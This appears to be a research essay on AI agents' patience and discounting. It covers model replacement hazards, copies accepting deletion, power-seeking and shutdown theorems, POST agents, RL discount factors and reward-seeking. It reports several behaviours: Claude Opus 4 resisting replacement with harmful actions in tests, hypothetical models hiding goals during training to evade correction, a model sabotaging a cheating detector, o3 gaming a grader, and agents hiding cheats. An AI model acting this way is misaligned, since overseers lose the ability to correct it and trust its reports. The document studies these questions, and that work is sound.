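| What has to survive | Yearly hazard | $80 in 60 days, valued today | Weight on an outcome in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
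| An instance that runs for an hour | above 8,000 | nothing | none |
| The model's share of the market | 3.2 | $47 | practically none |
| The model's availability | 0.69 | $71 | 0.1% |
| The goal, with q = 0.9 | 0.069 | $79 | 50% |
| The stored weights | 0.054 | $79 | 58% |
| A 40-year-old person | 0.0025 | $80 | 97% |

Over 60 days, the agent should take the $50 only if it depends on its own instance or on its model's share of the market. Over ten years, every kind of AI agent in the table has more reason to hurry than the person.

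Much therefore depends on q, which varies with the kind of goal. If the goal is to follow the owner's investment plan, q may be close to 1, because the plan is written down and the owner will give it to the next model too. For a goal that a model picked up by accident in training, q could be near zero, since the developer doesn't know about the goal, has no reason to reproduce it, and might remove it if they discovered it. An agent with such a hidden goal could therefore have a strong reason to act before its replacement arrives, although whether that would be wise also depends on its chances of success.

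Successors usually come from the same developer, which should raise q. Kim found that only 8% of applications switched to another company's model when theirs was retired, while around 70% stayed with the same company and most of the rest added a second supplier. Zhang and colleagues found, by contrast, that newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of the market share that a model loses. Both results can hold if most customers willing to switch have already left by the time a model is retired.

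Zhang and colleagues estimate that individual model versions lose value at a rate of 3.2 a year, while the capability that a developer carries into its next versions loses value at only 0.5 to 0.7. In the formula, these rates give a counterpart to q for capability of about 0.8. Goals could carry over better or worse than capability, since developers always want to pass capability on but may want to change how a model behaves.

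The formula also assumes that each replacement removes part of what is left of the agent's goal, but some goals may have a permanent core. If every developer trains every model to be helpful to its user, that part of an agent's goal will survive any number of replacements. With a core of 90%, an outcome ten years away would keep at least 90% of its weight, instead of the 50% that the formula gives for q = 0.9. An agent whose goal is mostly shared by all its successors could be almost as patient as one that never faced replacement.

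In fictional test scenarios that Anthropic describes, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. Its stronger objection to a successor with different values is consistent with an agent that cares about its goals. But it also objected to successors with similar values, which suggests either some attachment to its own existence or imitation of fictional characters who are threatened with being switched off.

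Before it was retired, Claude Opus 3 said in an interview that it was at peace with the prospect and hoped its "spark" would endure in future models. Nothing was at stake in the interview, and Anthropic warns that the context can bias such answers.

### Copies that accept their own end

An instance that shares its goal with other copies may have no reason to mind being deleted. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered this for emulations, hypothetical programs that would imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. An employer could save an emulation when it was most rested and alert, start a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than an hour.

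An emulation that cared mainly about itself would try to escape this arrangement, but one that cared about an aim it shared with the other copies would accept it, because a fresh copy would do the next job better. Shulman calls a group of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves in this way a superorganism.

People could come to this attitude in more than one way. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories and intentions, rather than identity itself. On that view, replacing an emulation with a copy made the night before may be no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, a little over a third thought that a person would survive the destruction of their body if a machine built an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that the person would die. People could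 also come to this attitude without any particular view of identity, just as a soldier may believe that death is final and still give her life for her country.

Shulman also explains why copies might come to care about one another. Suppose an emulation, A, is about to produce two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both. If B and C each care only about themselves, they will take things from each other that A would rather they shared. A therefore has a reason to ensure, before making the copies, that each will value the other as much as itself. Competition might have the same effect. If emulations become so cheap that wages fall to the cost of the computers they run on, groups whose members accept deletion could outbid the rest for hardware.

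Members of a superorganism might even agree to be deleted after a fixed time, to keep their values from drifting apart. Replacing an instance with a fresh copy of the same saved state gives a q of 1, so even hourly replacement would set back the shared goal only by losing whatever the old instance had learned and not written down. Such a group could carry out a plan lasting decades even if each member ran for less than a day.

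In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of emulations, or "ems". "Spurs", copies that an em makes at the start of a working day and that end or retire by its close, do most of the work. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the em loses the chance to learn from the task. Ems see the end of a spur as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, rather than as death. Retired ems can run slowly at very little cost, but the instability of their civilisation limits their lifespan, because it threatens all their copies together, however many backups they have.

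Hanson doubts that copies would need shared values to accept their end. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, he argues that ordinary contracts would mostly be enough. An em could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for itself. Shared values would be hard to maintain, because copies that do different jobs adapt to those jobs and grow different from each other, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. Restarting all the copies from a single saved state would keep them alike but slow down innovation.

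Which of them is right matters a great deal for patience. A copy that accepts its end because of a contract has no reason to care what happens afterwards, so it would not save resources or maintain equipment beyond its term unless someone paid it to. A copy that accepts its end for the sake of a shared goal would do both. The two might look equally calm about deletion, even though the first plans only a day ahead and the second possibly centuries.

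An AI instance that valued only itself would be more short-sighted than almost any human. If it expected to run for an hour, the $80 and anything due tomorrow would be worthless to it. It would care about the future only in wanting to run for longer, which might give it a reason to resist the end of its task. It is uncertain whether an instance of a current language model regards other instances as part of itself. For a model that seeks reward, this may depend on how training assigned the reward.

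### Why long survival is not enough

A low hazard rate removes only one reason for haste. In *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson is unsure that longer lifespans would get people to plan further ahead, since "even immortals can prioritize the short run". He thinks planning over long periods is much harder than over short ones. He notes that even machine-learning systems that developers select for the final outcome of a game mostly play by reacting to the immediate situation.

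He also blames weak accountability. A failed five-year plan can wreck a career, but someone who writes a bad fifty-year plan can have a comfortable career before anyone finds out. An AI agent whose model will be retired in sixteen months is in much the same position as the fifty-year planner, unless someone judges its successors on the results.

Hanson expects competition to eventually favour organisations that plan far ahead. He suggests putting slow ems in charge of long-term decisions, because they would naturally take longer views. An em that ran at a thousandth of human speed would experience a decade as less than four days. This would make the wait feel short, but it would not change what the em wanted. If an agent's goal expires on Friday, it should take the $50 today, even if its weights will last for centuries.

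## Goals with and without a time limit

An agent can be patient even if nobody gave it a discount rate, because later resources may serve its goal better than earlier ones. Suppose an AI agent has 100 units of resources and can turn each unit into one widget whenever it likes. Invested units grow by 10% after each full year, so if the agent invests all 100 for ten years, it will have 100 × 1.1¹⁰ units, or about 259. Nothing threatens the agent or its investments, and it values a widget made in ten years as much as one made today.

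If the agent wants to make as many widgets as possible with no deadline, it should wait, because it could make 259 instead of 100. If it wants to make as many as possible by 31 December, only a few months away, it should make 100 now, because the first year's growth would come too late. If it only wants to finish a report its owner assigned, it will spend what the report requires and have no use for the rest, however much it might grow.

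An economist watching the second agent would conclude that it gives full weight to everything before 31 December and none to anything afterwards. This discount function is extreme but time-consistent, because the cutoff date stays fixed as time passes.

An agent's goal also affects how long it needs to survive. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", and notes that survival helps a coffee-fetching agent only until it has fetched the coffee. An agent with a broader goal would have reason to survive, and to gather money and allies, for much longer.

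### The agent that never makes a widget

If the agent wants to make as many widgets as possible, with no time limit, it will never make any. After ten years, it can make 259 widgets immediately or 285 a year later. It has the same reason to wait as before, and will have it every year. Waiting T years yields 100 × 1.1^T widgets, which has no maximum, so the agent can always improve its plan by waiting another year.

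This differs from ordinary procrastination, in which someone puts off a tedious job by giving in each day to something more pleasant. The widget agent faces no such temptation, and it always ranks any two dates the same way.

Making widgets only from the returns doesn't solve the problem. The agent could make ten widgets a year forever without spending its original 100 units. But if it left everything invested for ten years first, it could then make about 26 a year, and by year 17 it would have made more in total. It would then have the same reason to wait another ten years.

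The paradox disappears when a goal has an end date. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) describes an early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which a superintelligent agent moves resources between regions of the universe. The agent adds up value without discounting, but only until a final time step.

A large enough hazard can also remove the paradox. If the agent has a chance p each year of losing everything, waiting a year multiplies its expected output by 1.1 × (1 − p), so waiting increases expected output only if p is below about 9.1%. An agent that depends on its model staying in service, with the 50% yearly chance of replacement assumed earlier, should make its 100 widgets today. One that only needs its stored weights to survive, at a risk of 5.2% a year, should keep waiting. If it waited a century, it would have a 0.5% chance of making nearly 1.4 million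 widgets. Its expected output would be about 6,600 widgets, so an agent that maximises expected output would accept those odds and prefer to wait even longer.

A steady discount rate above 9.1% a year would also stop the agent from waiting. Hyperbolic discounting wouldn't, because its discount rate falls too low at long delays. With a discount function of 1/(1 + t), where t is in years, the agent would rather make its widgets today than in ten years, but it would prefer waiting 39 years to either option.

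If growth slows down and there is some hazard, the agent has a definite date to stop waiting. Without a hazard, it would keep waiting for even the smallest gain. The table shows how the agent should behave under different conditions.

| Growth and risk | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 10% growth, no hazard | Waits forever |
| 10% growth, 5.2% yearly risk | Waits until it loses everything |
| 10% growth, 50% yearly risk | Makes 100 widgets now |
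| 10% growth, no hazard, end date in ten years | Waits ten years and makes 259 |
| Growth of 10%, then 9%, 8% and so on, with a 5.2% yearly risk | Waits five years and makes 147 if it survives |

No real investment grows at 10% forever, so an AI agent is unlikely to wait indefinitely. But if an owner tells an agent to make a fund as large as possible without saying when to spend it, the agent has a reason to avoid every withdrawal.

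### Goals that can be satisfied

A satiable goal is one that an agent can fully achieve, after which more resources are no use to it. Finishing the report is one example. Making 80 widgets is another, and the agent could do that today with 20 units to spare. An agent with a satiable goal won't always act quickly. If it wanted exactly 1,000 widgets, it would have to wait 25 years for its investments to grow enough, and then it would make the widgets and stop.

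Satiable goals also make gambling less attractive. An agent that needs 80 units and has 100 gains nothing from a venture that might leave it with 1,000 units or none. Thorstad mentions bounded utility, which limits how good an outcome can be, as one familiar way to make an agent less willing to take resources from some people to benefit others.

An agent may still have a use for leftover resources when its goal looks finished. If its goal is to write a correct report, for example, it can never be quite certain that the report is correct, and another round of checking might raise its confidence from 99% to 99.9%. An agent that wants to make success as likely as possible therefore has a reason to keep checking indefinitely, while one that only wants to be 99% sure can stop.

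Satisfying one goal can also free resources for another. Suppose an agent mainly wants a good score on its current task but also cares slightly about how many widgets will exist in a century. Once its score is safe, it has only the widgets left to spend effort on. It would still avoid stealing resources for them if getting caught would mean losing the score. So the agent could become both more cautious and more interested in the distant future.

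### Whether training limits how far goals reach

Developers don't write an AI agent's goals directly, so whether a goal has a time limit depends on what the agent learned in training. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that goals have no time limit by default. If developers train a model to solve maths problems and allow it five minutes for each, the natural goal for it to learn is to solve the problem, and it need not stop caring about the solution when the five minutes are up. Making the model indifferent to everything after a certain time would take extra work, which developers may not know how to do, or may not want to do if they need the model to pursue long-term goals.

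Carlsmith also considers a model that developers train to collect gold coins in a game. It might learn the goal of getting coins in the current episode or over all time. If the model hasn't learned that other episodes exist, or rarely gets a chance to give up coins now for more later, both goals lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so training can't favour the limited goal.

He counters that training penalises sacrifices made for later results. If the maths model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, it might improve the odds of an eventual solution, but it would get a low score. Training would then make such letters less likely. Developers can also test for this behaviour by offering the coin-collecting model fewer coins in this episode in exchange for more in total, and train it to refuse.

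This test works best on a model that doesn't yet understand that it is in training. A model that did understand, and that wanted coins over all time, might refuse the trade and take the coins in front of it so that developers wouldn't change its goal. The developers could then mistake this patient model for one that cared only about the present.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Training can remove a model's habit of sacrificing present reward only if the model shows that habit during training. Short, self-contained tasks offer few chances to do so, so a goal with no time limit could survive training on many such tasks. But a model whose goal has no time limit can still not care about the future. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants its answer to be honest and doesn't care what the answer leads to. It has no discount rate or deadline, but investing for ten years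 would not serve its goal.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between "model time" and "calendar time". Developers may think of an episode as lasting an hour, while the model tracks steps in a simulated world, words exchanged with a user, or clicks. A model that learned to finish errands within 100 clicks might take a minute to use them, or a year if its user was slow to reply. Training can also pause and restart without the model detecting it. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that reach beyond the episode more likely, because keeping a goal within an episode requires a limit specifically in calendar time.

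A limit in model time could make an agent look patient in some situations and impatient in others. An agent that cared only about its next 100 clicks would wait 60 days for $80 if waiting took a single click. It would not wait an hour if it had to click every ten seconds to check a screen, because it would run out of clicks before the money arrived.

Goals may also change when an agent thinks about them. Carlsmith suggests that training might first give a model a jumble of habits and impulses that favour gold coins, and that the model might later decide it really wants as many coins as possible over all time. Some people have adopted very long-term goals after studying moral philosophy. He doubts that their example tells us much about AI, because many people never reflect like this, and those who do often still choose short-term goals.

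### Rational agents that reverse their plans

The widget agents all keep to their plans, but rationality does not require this. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, point out that economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) and picks the one it ranks highest. An agent can meet this definition and still rank the same options differently tomorrow.

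In their example, an agent discounts by 1/(1 + t), with t in days. On Monday it considers a choice it will face on Tuesday, between 16 units of money that day and 30 on Wednesday. The 16 are worth 16/2 = 8 to it and the 30 are worth 30/3 = 10, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday the 16 are worth 16 and the 30 are worth 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16. Each choice is the best one according to the agent's preferences that day.

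One argument is that an AI's preferences would almost certainly be inconsistent over time if they emerged unpredictably from its code, because most discount functions are inconsistent. This is weak, because training doesn't pick discount functions at random. An agent that doesn't discount at all is consistent, and so is one with a fixed deadline. The argument that an AI might pick up inconsistency from human preferences is stronger, because people often do reverse their choices.

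A common reply is that a capable AI would notice the problem and rewrite itself. On Monday, the agent disapproves of what it will do on Tuesday, so it has a reason to prevent it. Miller and Yampolskiy show how it could do so, by changing its discount function to

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the time since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 are worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 are worth 30/3 = 10, just as they were on Monday, and the agent waits.

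An agent that made this change would grow more patient with age. On the day of the change, a one-day delay halves the value of an immediate reward. A year later, the same delay lowers an immediate reward's value by only about 0.3%. An agent that rewrote itself on Tuesday would make its preference for the 16 permanent, so two instances of the same model could commit themselves to opposite plans because they made the change on different days.

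Miller and Yampolskiy give several reasons why an AI might not rewrite itself. Its developers may have blocked it from changing its own goals, or it might dislike the change. If it planned to escape human control, it might delay the rewrite to hide its ability to alter itself. In an extreme case, it might be in too much of a hurry to claim distant galaxies to spare the few nanoseconds needed. It could also force its future self to obey without changing that self's preferences, for example by leaving it with less intelligence or information. The formula also has a weakness, because m requires an agreed measure of elapsed time, and a copy that travelled near the speed of light would return with a different value.

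The reply therefore works only for an agent that foresees its reversal and can act to prevent it. A language model instance usually can't edit its own weights, although it can leave written instructions for a later instance, which may not follow them. Some agents shouldn't want to rewrite themselves. Gabaix and Laibson's forecasting agent, for example, reverses its choices only because it has learned more.

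### Discounting in the power-seeking theorems

Several theorems connect an agent's discount factor to whether it would resist shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) model the world as a set of states, each with a reward, and shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. They ask which action would be best under most possible assignments of rewards to states. Shutdown leads to one state and staying on usually leads to many, so under most assignments the agent can reach a better state by staying on.

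Gamma affects how much this matters. Suppose an agent can shut down or walk into a hall that leads to nine rooms, and can stay in any of the rooms for good. The rewards of all these states are random and independent. With a gamma of 0, the agent compares only the rewards of shutdown and the hall, so it shuts down half the time. With a gamma close to 1, the hall's reward hardly matters, and the agent chooses the best of ten final states, which are shutdown and the nine rooms, so it shuts down only a tenth of the time. A patient agent with a random goal would therefore avoid shutdown more often than an impatient one.

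Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open tends to be the best policy at any gamma, but only in environments with a particular kind of symmetry. Their wider result about avoiding shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, the limit as gamma approaches 1. Such an agent ignores any temporary loss. It could also put off its work for a thousand years without lowering its average, so it faces a version of the widget problem. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with a gamma close to 1 would gather resources at the expense of others.

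Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider a trained agent in a new situation. They take a reward function that favours shutdown and swap the rewards for shutdown and for a state that the agent can keep returning to. If gamma is high enough, the agent now prefers to stay on. Suppose it could get a reward of 1 immediately by shutting down, or a reward of 1 every ten steps by continuing. With a gamma of 0.9, the rewards from continuing are worth about 0.54 in total, so it shuts down. With a gamma of 0.99, they are worth about 9.5, so it continues.

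Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we can learn little from these theorems about what real agents would do. An agent acts on the rewards it has, even if most rearrangements of those rewards would favour something else. The rearrangements would matter to us if developers could easily have produced one by accident, but that needs a separate argument. He also objects that "power" in the theorems only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that valued shutdown above everything else would have the most power when it was off.

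He tests the counting argument by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either this would work on real agents and be an easy way to make them harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much like being switched off. In the second case, counting states is a poor guide to what the agent would do.

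In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) criticises Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all reward functions that fit the training are equally likely to result from it. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one before. Language models also apply lessons from familiar cases to new ones, though imperfectly.

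Thorstad's criticism undermines the counting of reward functions, but gamma's effect doesn't depend on that counting. If an agent wants something it can keep collecting, a higher gamma gives it a stronger reason to survive. A higher gamma would also make an agent that values human control care more about whether humans will still have control in ten years. Patience gives more weight to the long-term part of a goal, so whether patience is dangerous depends on what that part is.

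### Agents with no preference about how long they run

One proposal would let an agent plan patiently without giving it a reason to resist shutdown. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens from the agent's start until its shutdown. An agent that makes widgets and is trained this way would prefer 259 widgets to 258 in a ten-year run, and 100 to 99 in a one-day run. But it would have no preference between 100 widgets in a day and 259 in ten years.

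Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between the two runs, one more widget in the ten-year run would make it prefer that run and resist an early shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST would still have no preference if the ten-year run yielded 260 widgets, or 1,000.

Thornley proves that POST, along with some other conditions, leads an agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of run is. Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources, and its owner will toss a coin to decide whether to shut it down today, after it has made 100 widgets, or in ten years, after it has made 259. The agent could spend 10 units to rig the coin and guarantee the ten years. An ordinary widget maximiser would do this, because the remaining 90 units would grow into 233 widgets, while a fair toss gives it only about 180 on average. The POST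 agent would leave the coin alone, because rigging it would mean making 90 widgets instead of 100 if the run is short, and 233 instead of 259 if it is long. Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, expect such agents not to spend resources on resisting shutdown for the same reason.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. He describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in small grid games where pressing a button makes the game longer. Their training method lowers the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length. The agents learned to choose each length about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they chose. If a two-step game yields one coin and a five-step game yields two, an ordinary agent would press the button and get two coins,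 while a neutral one would average 1.5. If the longer game yielded 100 coins, the neutral agent would still choose it only half the time and average 50.5.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. The POST agent likewise ignores its own effect on how long it runs. Thornley's proposal relies on this, so the agent will inevitably perform somewhat worse whenever a longer run would be more productive. The loss should be small if the owner decides how long the agent runs and the agent only has to do good work in the time it gets.

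Another objection is that POST might not last. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to commit or modify themselves in ways that fill the gaps. Suppose a POST agent expects to make 100 widgets today and then shut down. Someone offers to swap this for 259 widgets in ten years, and the agent accepts because it has no preference between the two. It then accepts a second swap, for 99 widgets today, which by its own standards is worse than the 100 it started with. An agent that foresaw this might give itself a complete ranking, and the ranking could favour longer runs.

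In reply, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses theorems to argue that such agents need not follow plans that are worse by their own standards. For example, the agent could make it a rule to refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up. It could still swap 100 widgets today for 259 in ten years, but it would refuse the 99. With this rule, it has no losses to avoid by completing its preferences, so it has less reason to rewrite itself than the agent that takes 16 on Tuesday after planning to wait for 30.

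## Discount factors and episode length in training

In reinforcement learning, developers have two main ways to control how far ahead a learner looks. They can lower the discount factor, gamma, which reduces the weight of later rewards, or they can end the episode sooner, which excludes any rewards after that point. Training for game-playing programs often relied on gamma, but language-model training hardly uses it, so episode length is the main limit.

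### What gamma does

A learner tries to maximise its return, the weighted sum of the rewards still to come. At step t, the return is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

A reward on the next step counts in full, and each further step of delay multiplies its weight by gamma until the episode ends. Suppose each step is a day, and the agent can collect $50 on the next step or $80 sixty steps after that. With a gamma of 0.99, the $80 is weighted by 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55, and adds about $43.80 to the return, so the agent does better to take the $50. With a gamma of 0.999, the $80 adds about $75.30, so the agent does better to wait. The two options are equal at a gamma of about 0.992.

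If the episode never ends, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), and this sum is the effective horizon. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight keeps shrinking with distance. A reward one effective horizon away has about 37% of its full weight, and one five horizons away has less than 1%.

| Gamma | Effective horizon | Weight after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
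| 0.99 | 100 steps | 37% | 0.004% | practically none |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 steps | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 1 | the whole episode | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A step can be any length of time. OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, acted on every fourth frame of a game that ran at 30 frames a second, so each step lasted about 0.13 seconds. During a training run in 2018, OpenAI raised gamma from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the effective horizon from 500 steps (67 seconds) to about 3,300 steps (a little over seven minutes). A match lasted about 45 minutes, so even with the higher gamma, at the start of a match its result had only about 0.25% of its full weight. OpenAI therefore also rewarded the system along the way, for things like collecting gold and killing opponents. An agent that traded once a day with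 a gamma of 0.9997 would have an effective horizon of about nine years.

### Why developers lower gamma

A person who discounted money at OpenAI Five's final rate would value $100 an hour from now at 3 cents. Throughout training, OpenAI wanted the system to win matches, and it changed the discount factor (gamma) to help the system learn, not to make it this impatient.

A low gamma makes learning easier because distant rewards are noisy. A reward 1,000 steps away depends on luck and on 1,000 later actions, most of which have little to do with the current one. Giving distant rewards less weight removes much of this noise, so the learner picks up short-term skills faster but learns less about long-term consequences. Many algorithms also estimate the value of a situation partly from their own estimate of the next one, which lets errors build up. A steady error of 1 point per step can add up to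 100 points with a gamma of 0.99 and to 1,000 points with 0.999. For a task that never ends, gamma has to be below 1 or the return could grow without limit, the same problem that kept the widget agent waiting forever.

The best value of gamma can also depend on the algorithm. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, trained two standard algorithms, DDQN and PPO, to adjust an optimisation program while it was running. Ordinary discounting hurt performance when some runs lasted much longer than others. Setting gamma to 1 solved this for DDQN but made PPO's estimates too noisy. The researchers wanted the same result from both algorithms, so their choice of gamma doesn't reflect how much they cared about the future.

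Gamma is also part of the training program, not the finished model. It influences what the model learns by affecting which behaviour earns the highest return, but a language model doesn't use gamma when responding to an offer of $50.

### Why language models use a gamma of 1

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all language-model training sets gamma to 1. At each step, the model usually writes one token, which is a word or piece of a word. The episode ends when the model writes an end marker or reaches a maximum length. The model often gets a single reward at that point, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since every episode ends, the return stays finite without discounting.

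With a gamma of 1, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model takes 500 tokens or 23,000 to reach it. Lowering gamma only slightly, to 0.9999, would cut the reward to 0.95 for the short answer and 0.10 for the long one. The model would learn to stop thinking early, even on problems that need the extra work. Yang and colleagues suggest that a gamma below 1 could be a simple way to discourage rambling, but researchers have hardly tried it.

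Developers usually control length in other ways. Yang and colleagues describe one method that gives no reward to any answer over a token limit and gradually lowers that limit. Other methods subtract a penalty that grows with the answer's length, or train the model to keep to a token budget stated in the prompt. These methods also make a model less likely to put in effort now for a better result later. But they penalize the number of tokens rather than the time that passes, so a model that learned to be brief might still wait 60 days for $80 if waiting took one short command.

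Training with a gamma of 1 doesn't reward perfect patience either. Rewards count in full until the episode ends and not at all afterwards, as with the widget agent that had a deadline of 31 December. If a training exercise simulates 60 days of trading, an agent that waits for the $80 will score better than one that takes the $50. If the exercise stops on day 30 and scores the agent by its cash, the agent that took the $50 will do better. The designer may have picked 30 days only to save computing time.

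### How long episodes are

Episodes have become much longer as developers have moved from training question-answering models to training agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) is the source for the first three rows of the table, and *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the last. A turn is one response from the model, usually followed by a result from a tool.

| Training task | Typical episode |
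|---|---|
| Easy maths problem | about 500 tokens |
| Hard competition maths | 10,000 to over 30,000 tokens |
| Agent that uses tools | 10 to over 100 turns, often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens |
| Reproducing a research paper | stopped after 2, 4 or 6 hours, though the full task can take over 12 |

Even a 12-hour episode is short compared with most investments. A 60-day wait for a payment is 120 times as long. Longer episodes also make it harder to work out which actions caused the result. Zhang points out that if an agent makes one bad tool call on its third turn and then fails, common training methods penalise dozens of good later actions as much as the bad call.

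Time is the other obstacle. Suppose training takes 1,000 rounds, and each round can't end until its episodes finish. Waiting for episodes would then take about a week if they last ten minutes, 500 days if they last 12 hours, and 83 years if they last a month. Running thousands of episodes at once provides more data per round but doesn't make any episode finish sooner.

Liu and colleagues considered reinforcement learning on full 12-hour tasks infeasible, so they trained their agent, KLong, in three stages, stopping each attempt after two hours in the first, four in the second and six in the third. Another model scored what KLong had produced by then. KLong's average score on a test of reproducing research papers rose from 55.9 before these stages to 57.3 after the first, 58.7 after the second and 62.6 after the third. Longer episodes may explain much of this gain, although the agent also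 received more training at each stage.

Before reinforcement learning, the agent learned to imitate long records of a stronger model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, doing the same kind of work. This raised the average length of its attempts from 1.5 hours to 8.9 hours, which was longer than any of the episodes later used in reinforcement learning. Episode length limits what the reward can depend on, but an agent can learn from imitation to work for longer than an episode lasts.

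### The horizon of the goal

A model's learned goal can also extend further into the future than the reward did, or less far. As Carlsmith argued about short tasks, a goal may have no time limit because training never gave the model a reason to learn one. For longer episodes, he considers a model trained on the results of its actions a month later. Training would penalise this model for ignoring next week but couldn't penalise it for ignoring the year five trillion, because no reward can depend on events that haven't happened yet. As with shorter episodes, training would also discourage sacrifices for the sake of distant galaxies.

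Carlsmith still suspects that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. A model that has to plan for a month gets used to thinking about long-term consequences and becomes better at predicting them. If it then acquired a goal about the far future, it would already have the skills to pursue it. He also has a hunch, which he admits he finds hard to justify, that a model trained to care about a year would more easily come to care about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes.

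Developers can also use short episodes to teach long-term goals on purpose. A company that wants an agent to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year for each reward, but it can have someone read the agent's plan today and score it by how much profit it will probably make. The episode might last an hour even though the goal is a year away. This could fail if the agent learned to impress the scorer instead of writing profitable plans. It could also produce a different long-term goal from the one the company wanted, because a forecast reveals less about a plan than its real outcome would. For example, the scorer might not foresee that a plan would make a profit by harming customers.

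The length of an agent's training episodes is weak evidence about its patience. An agent trained on hour-long episodes could care about the next decade if its graders rewarded sensible ten-year plans, while one trained on month-long episodes might care only about its score at the end of the month.

### Models that care about their score

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader, the process that scores it, rewards. In one example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for an odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model gave an even number.

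A reward seeker's patience depends on which rewards it cares about. An on-episode reward seeker wants only a high score in the current episode. It would wait for the $80 if it thought the grader approved of waiting, and take the $50 if it thought the grader wanted quick results. It would have no reason to build up money or influence for use after the episode. A beyond-episode reward seeker also wants high scores in later episodes, perhaps for every instance that runs from the same weights. It could be patient for its own reasons, because giving up some reward now might bring more later. It might also want money if that could help it gain control over how developers score future models.

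A model could start out with the broader goal because of how people write about AI and how developers train it. Most text refers to a model by a single name, as if all its instances were one individual, and some developers train their models to have a stable character in every conversation. A model that began to care about reward might therefore take "my reward" to mean the reward of all its instances. One experiment weakly supports this. Researchers trained a model to cheat for reward and then asked it to write instructions for a system that would detect such cheating. The model deliberately weakened the instructions, even though nobody would use the detector in that episode. But the researchers had built this model to cheat, so ordinary training may not produce the same behaviour.

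Training can weaken the broader goal of getting reward beyond the current episode only if acting on that goal sometimes lowers the current score. In most current training this seldom happens because each episode is separate, but that may change. Some developers have tried adding a second episode that scores the model on how honestly it confesses what it did in the first. A model that seeks reward beyond the episode might hide a successful cheat so that developers don't fix the flaw it exploited, and it would then score badly on the confession. Instances working on the same coding project could face the same conflict if each earned reward only for its own part and lost time by helping the others.

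When the two goals conflict, training might narrow the model's goal to the current episode. This would be a small change, because the model would still seek reward, and only whose reward it sought would change. But the model might instead learn to protect its goal, as the coin-collecting model could, by acting exactly like an on-episode reward seeker during training. This takes patience, because the model gives up chances to help other instances now in order to get much more reward later. A beyond-episode reward seeker whose goal covered only the next few days would have no reason to do it.

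Guarding would also be harder for this kind of model than for one with an unrelated goal. A model that wanted to make paperclips would find nothing in a maths exercise that served its goal, whereas a beyond-episode reward seeker would constantly see small chances to help other instances and might give itself away. On the other hand, it would already be in the habit of working out what its graders want. It would also gain from being released to the public, which an on-episode reward seeker would not, so it would have a reason to behave well in safety tests that could block its release.

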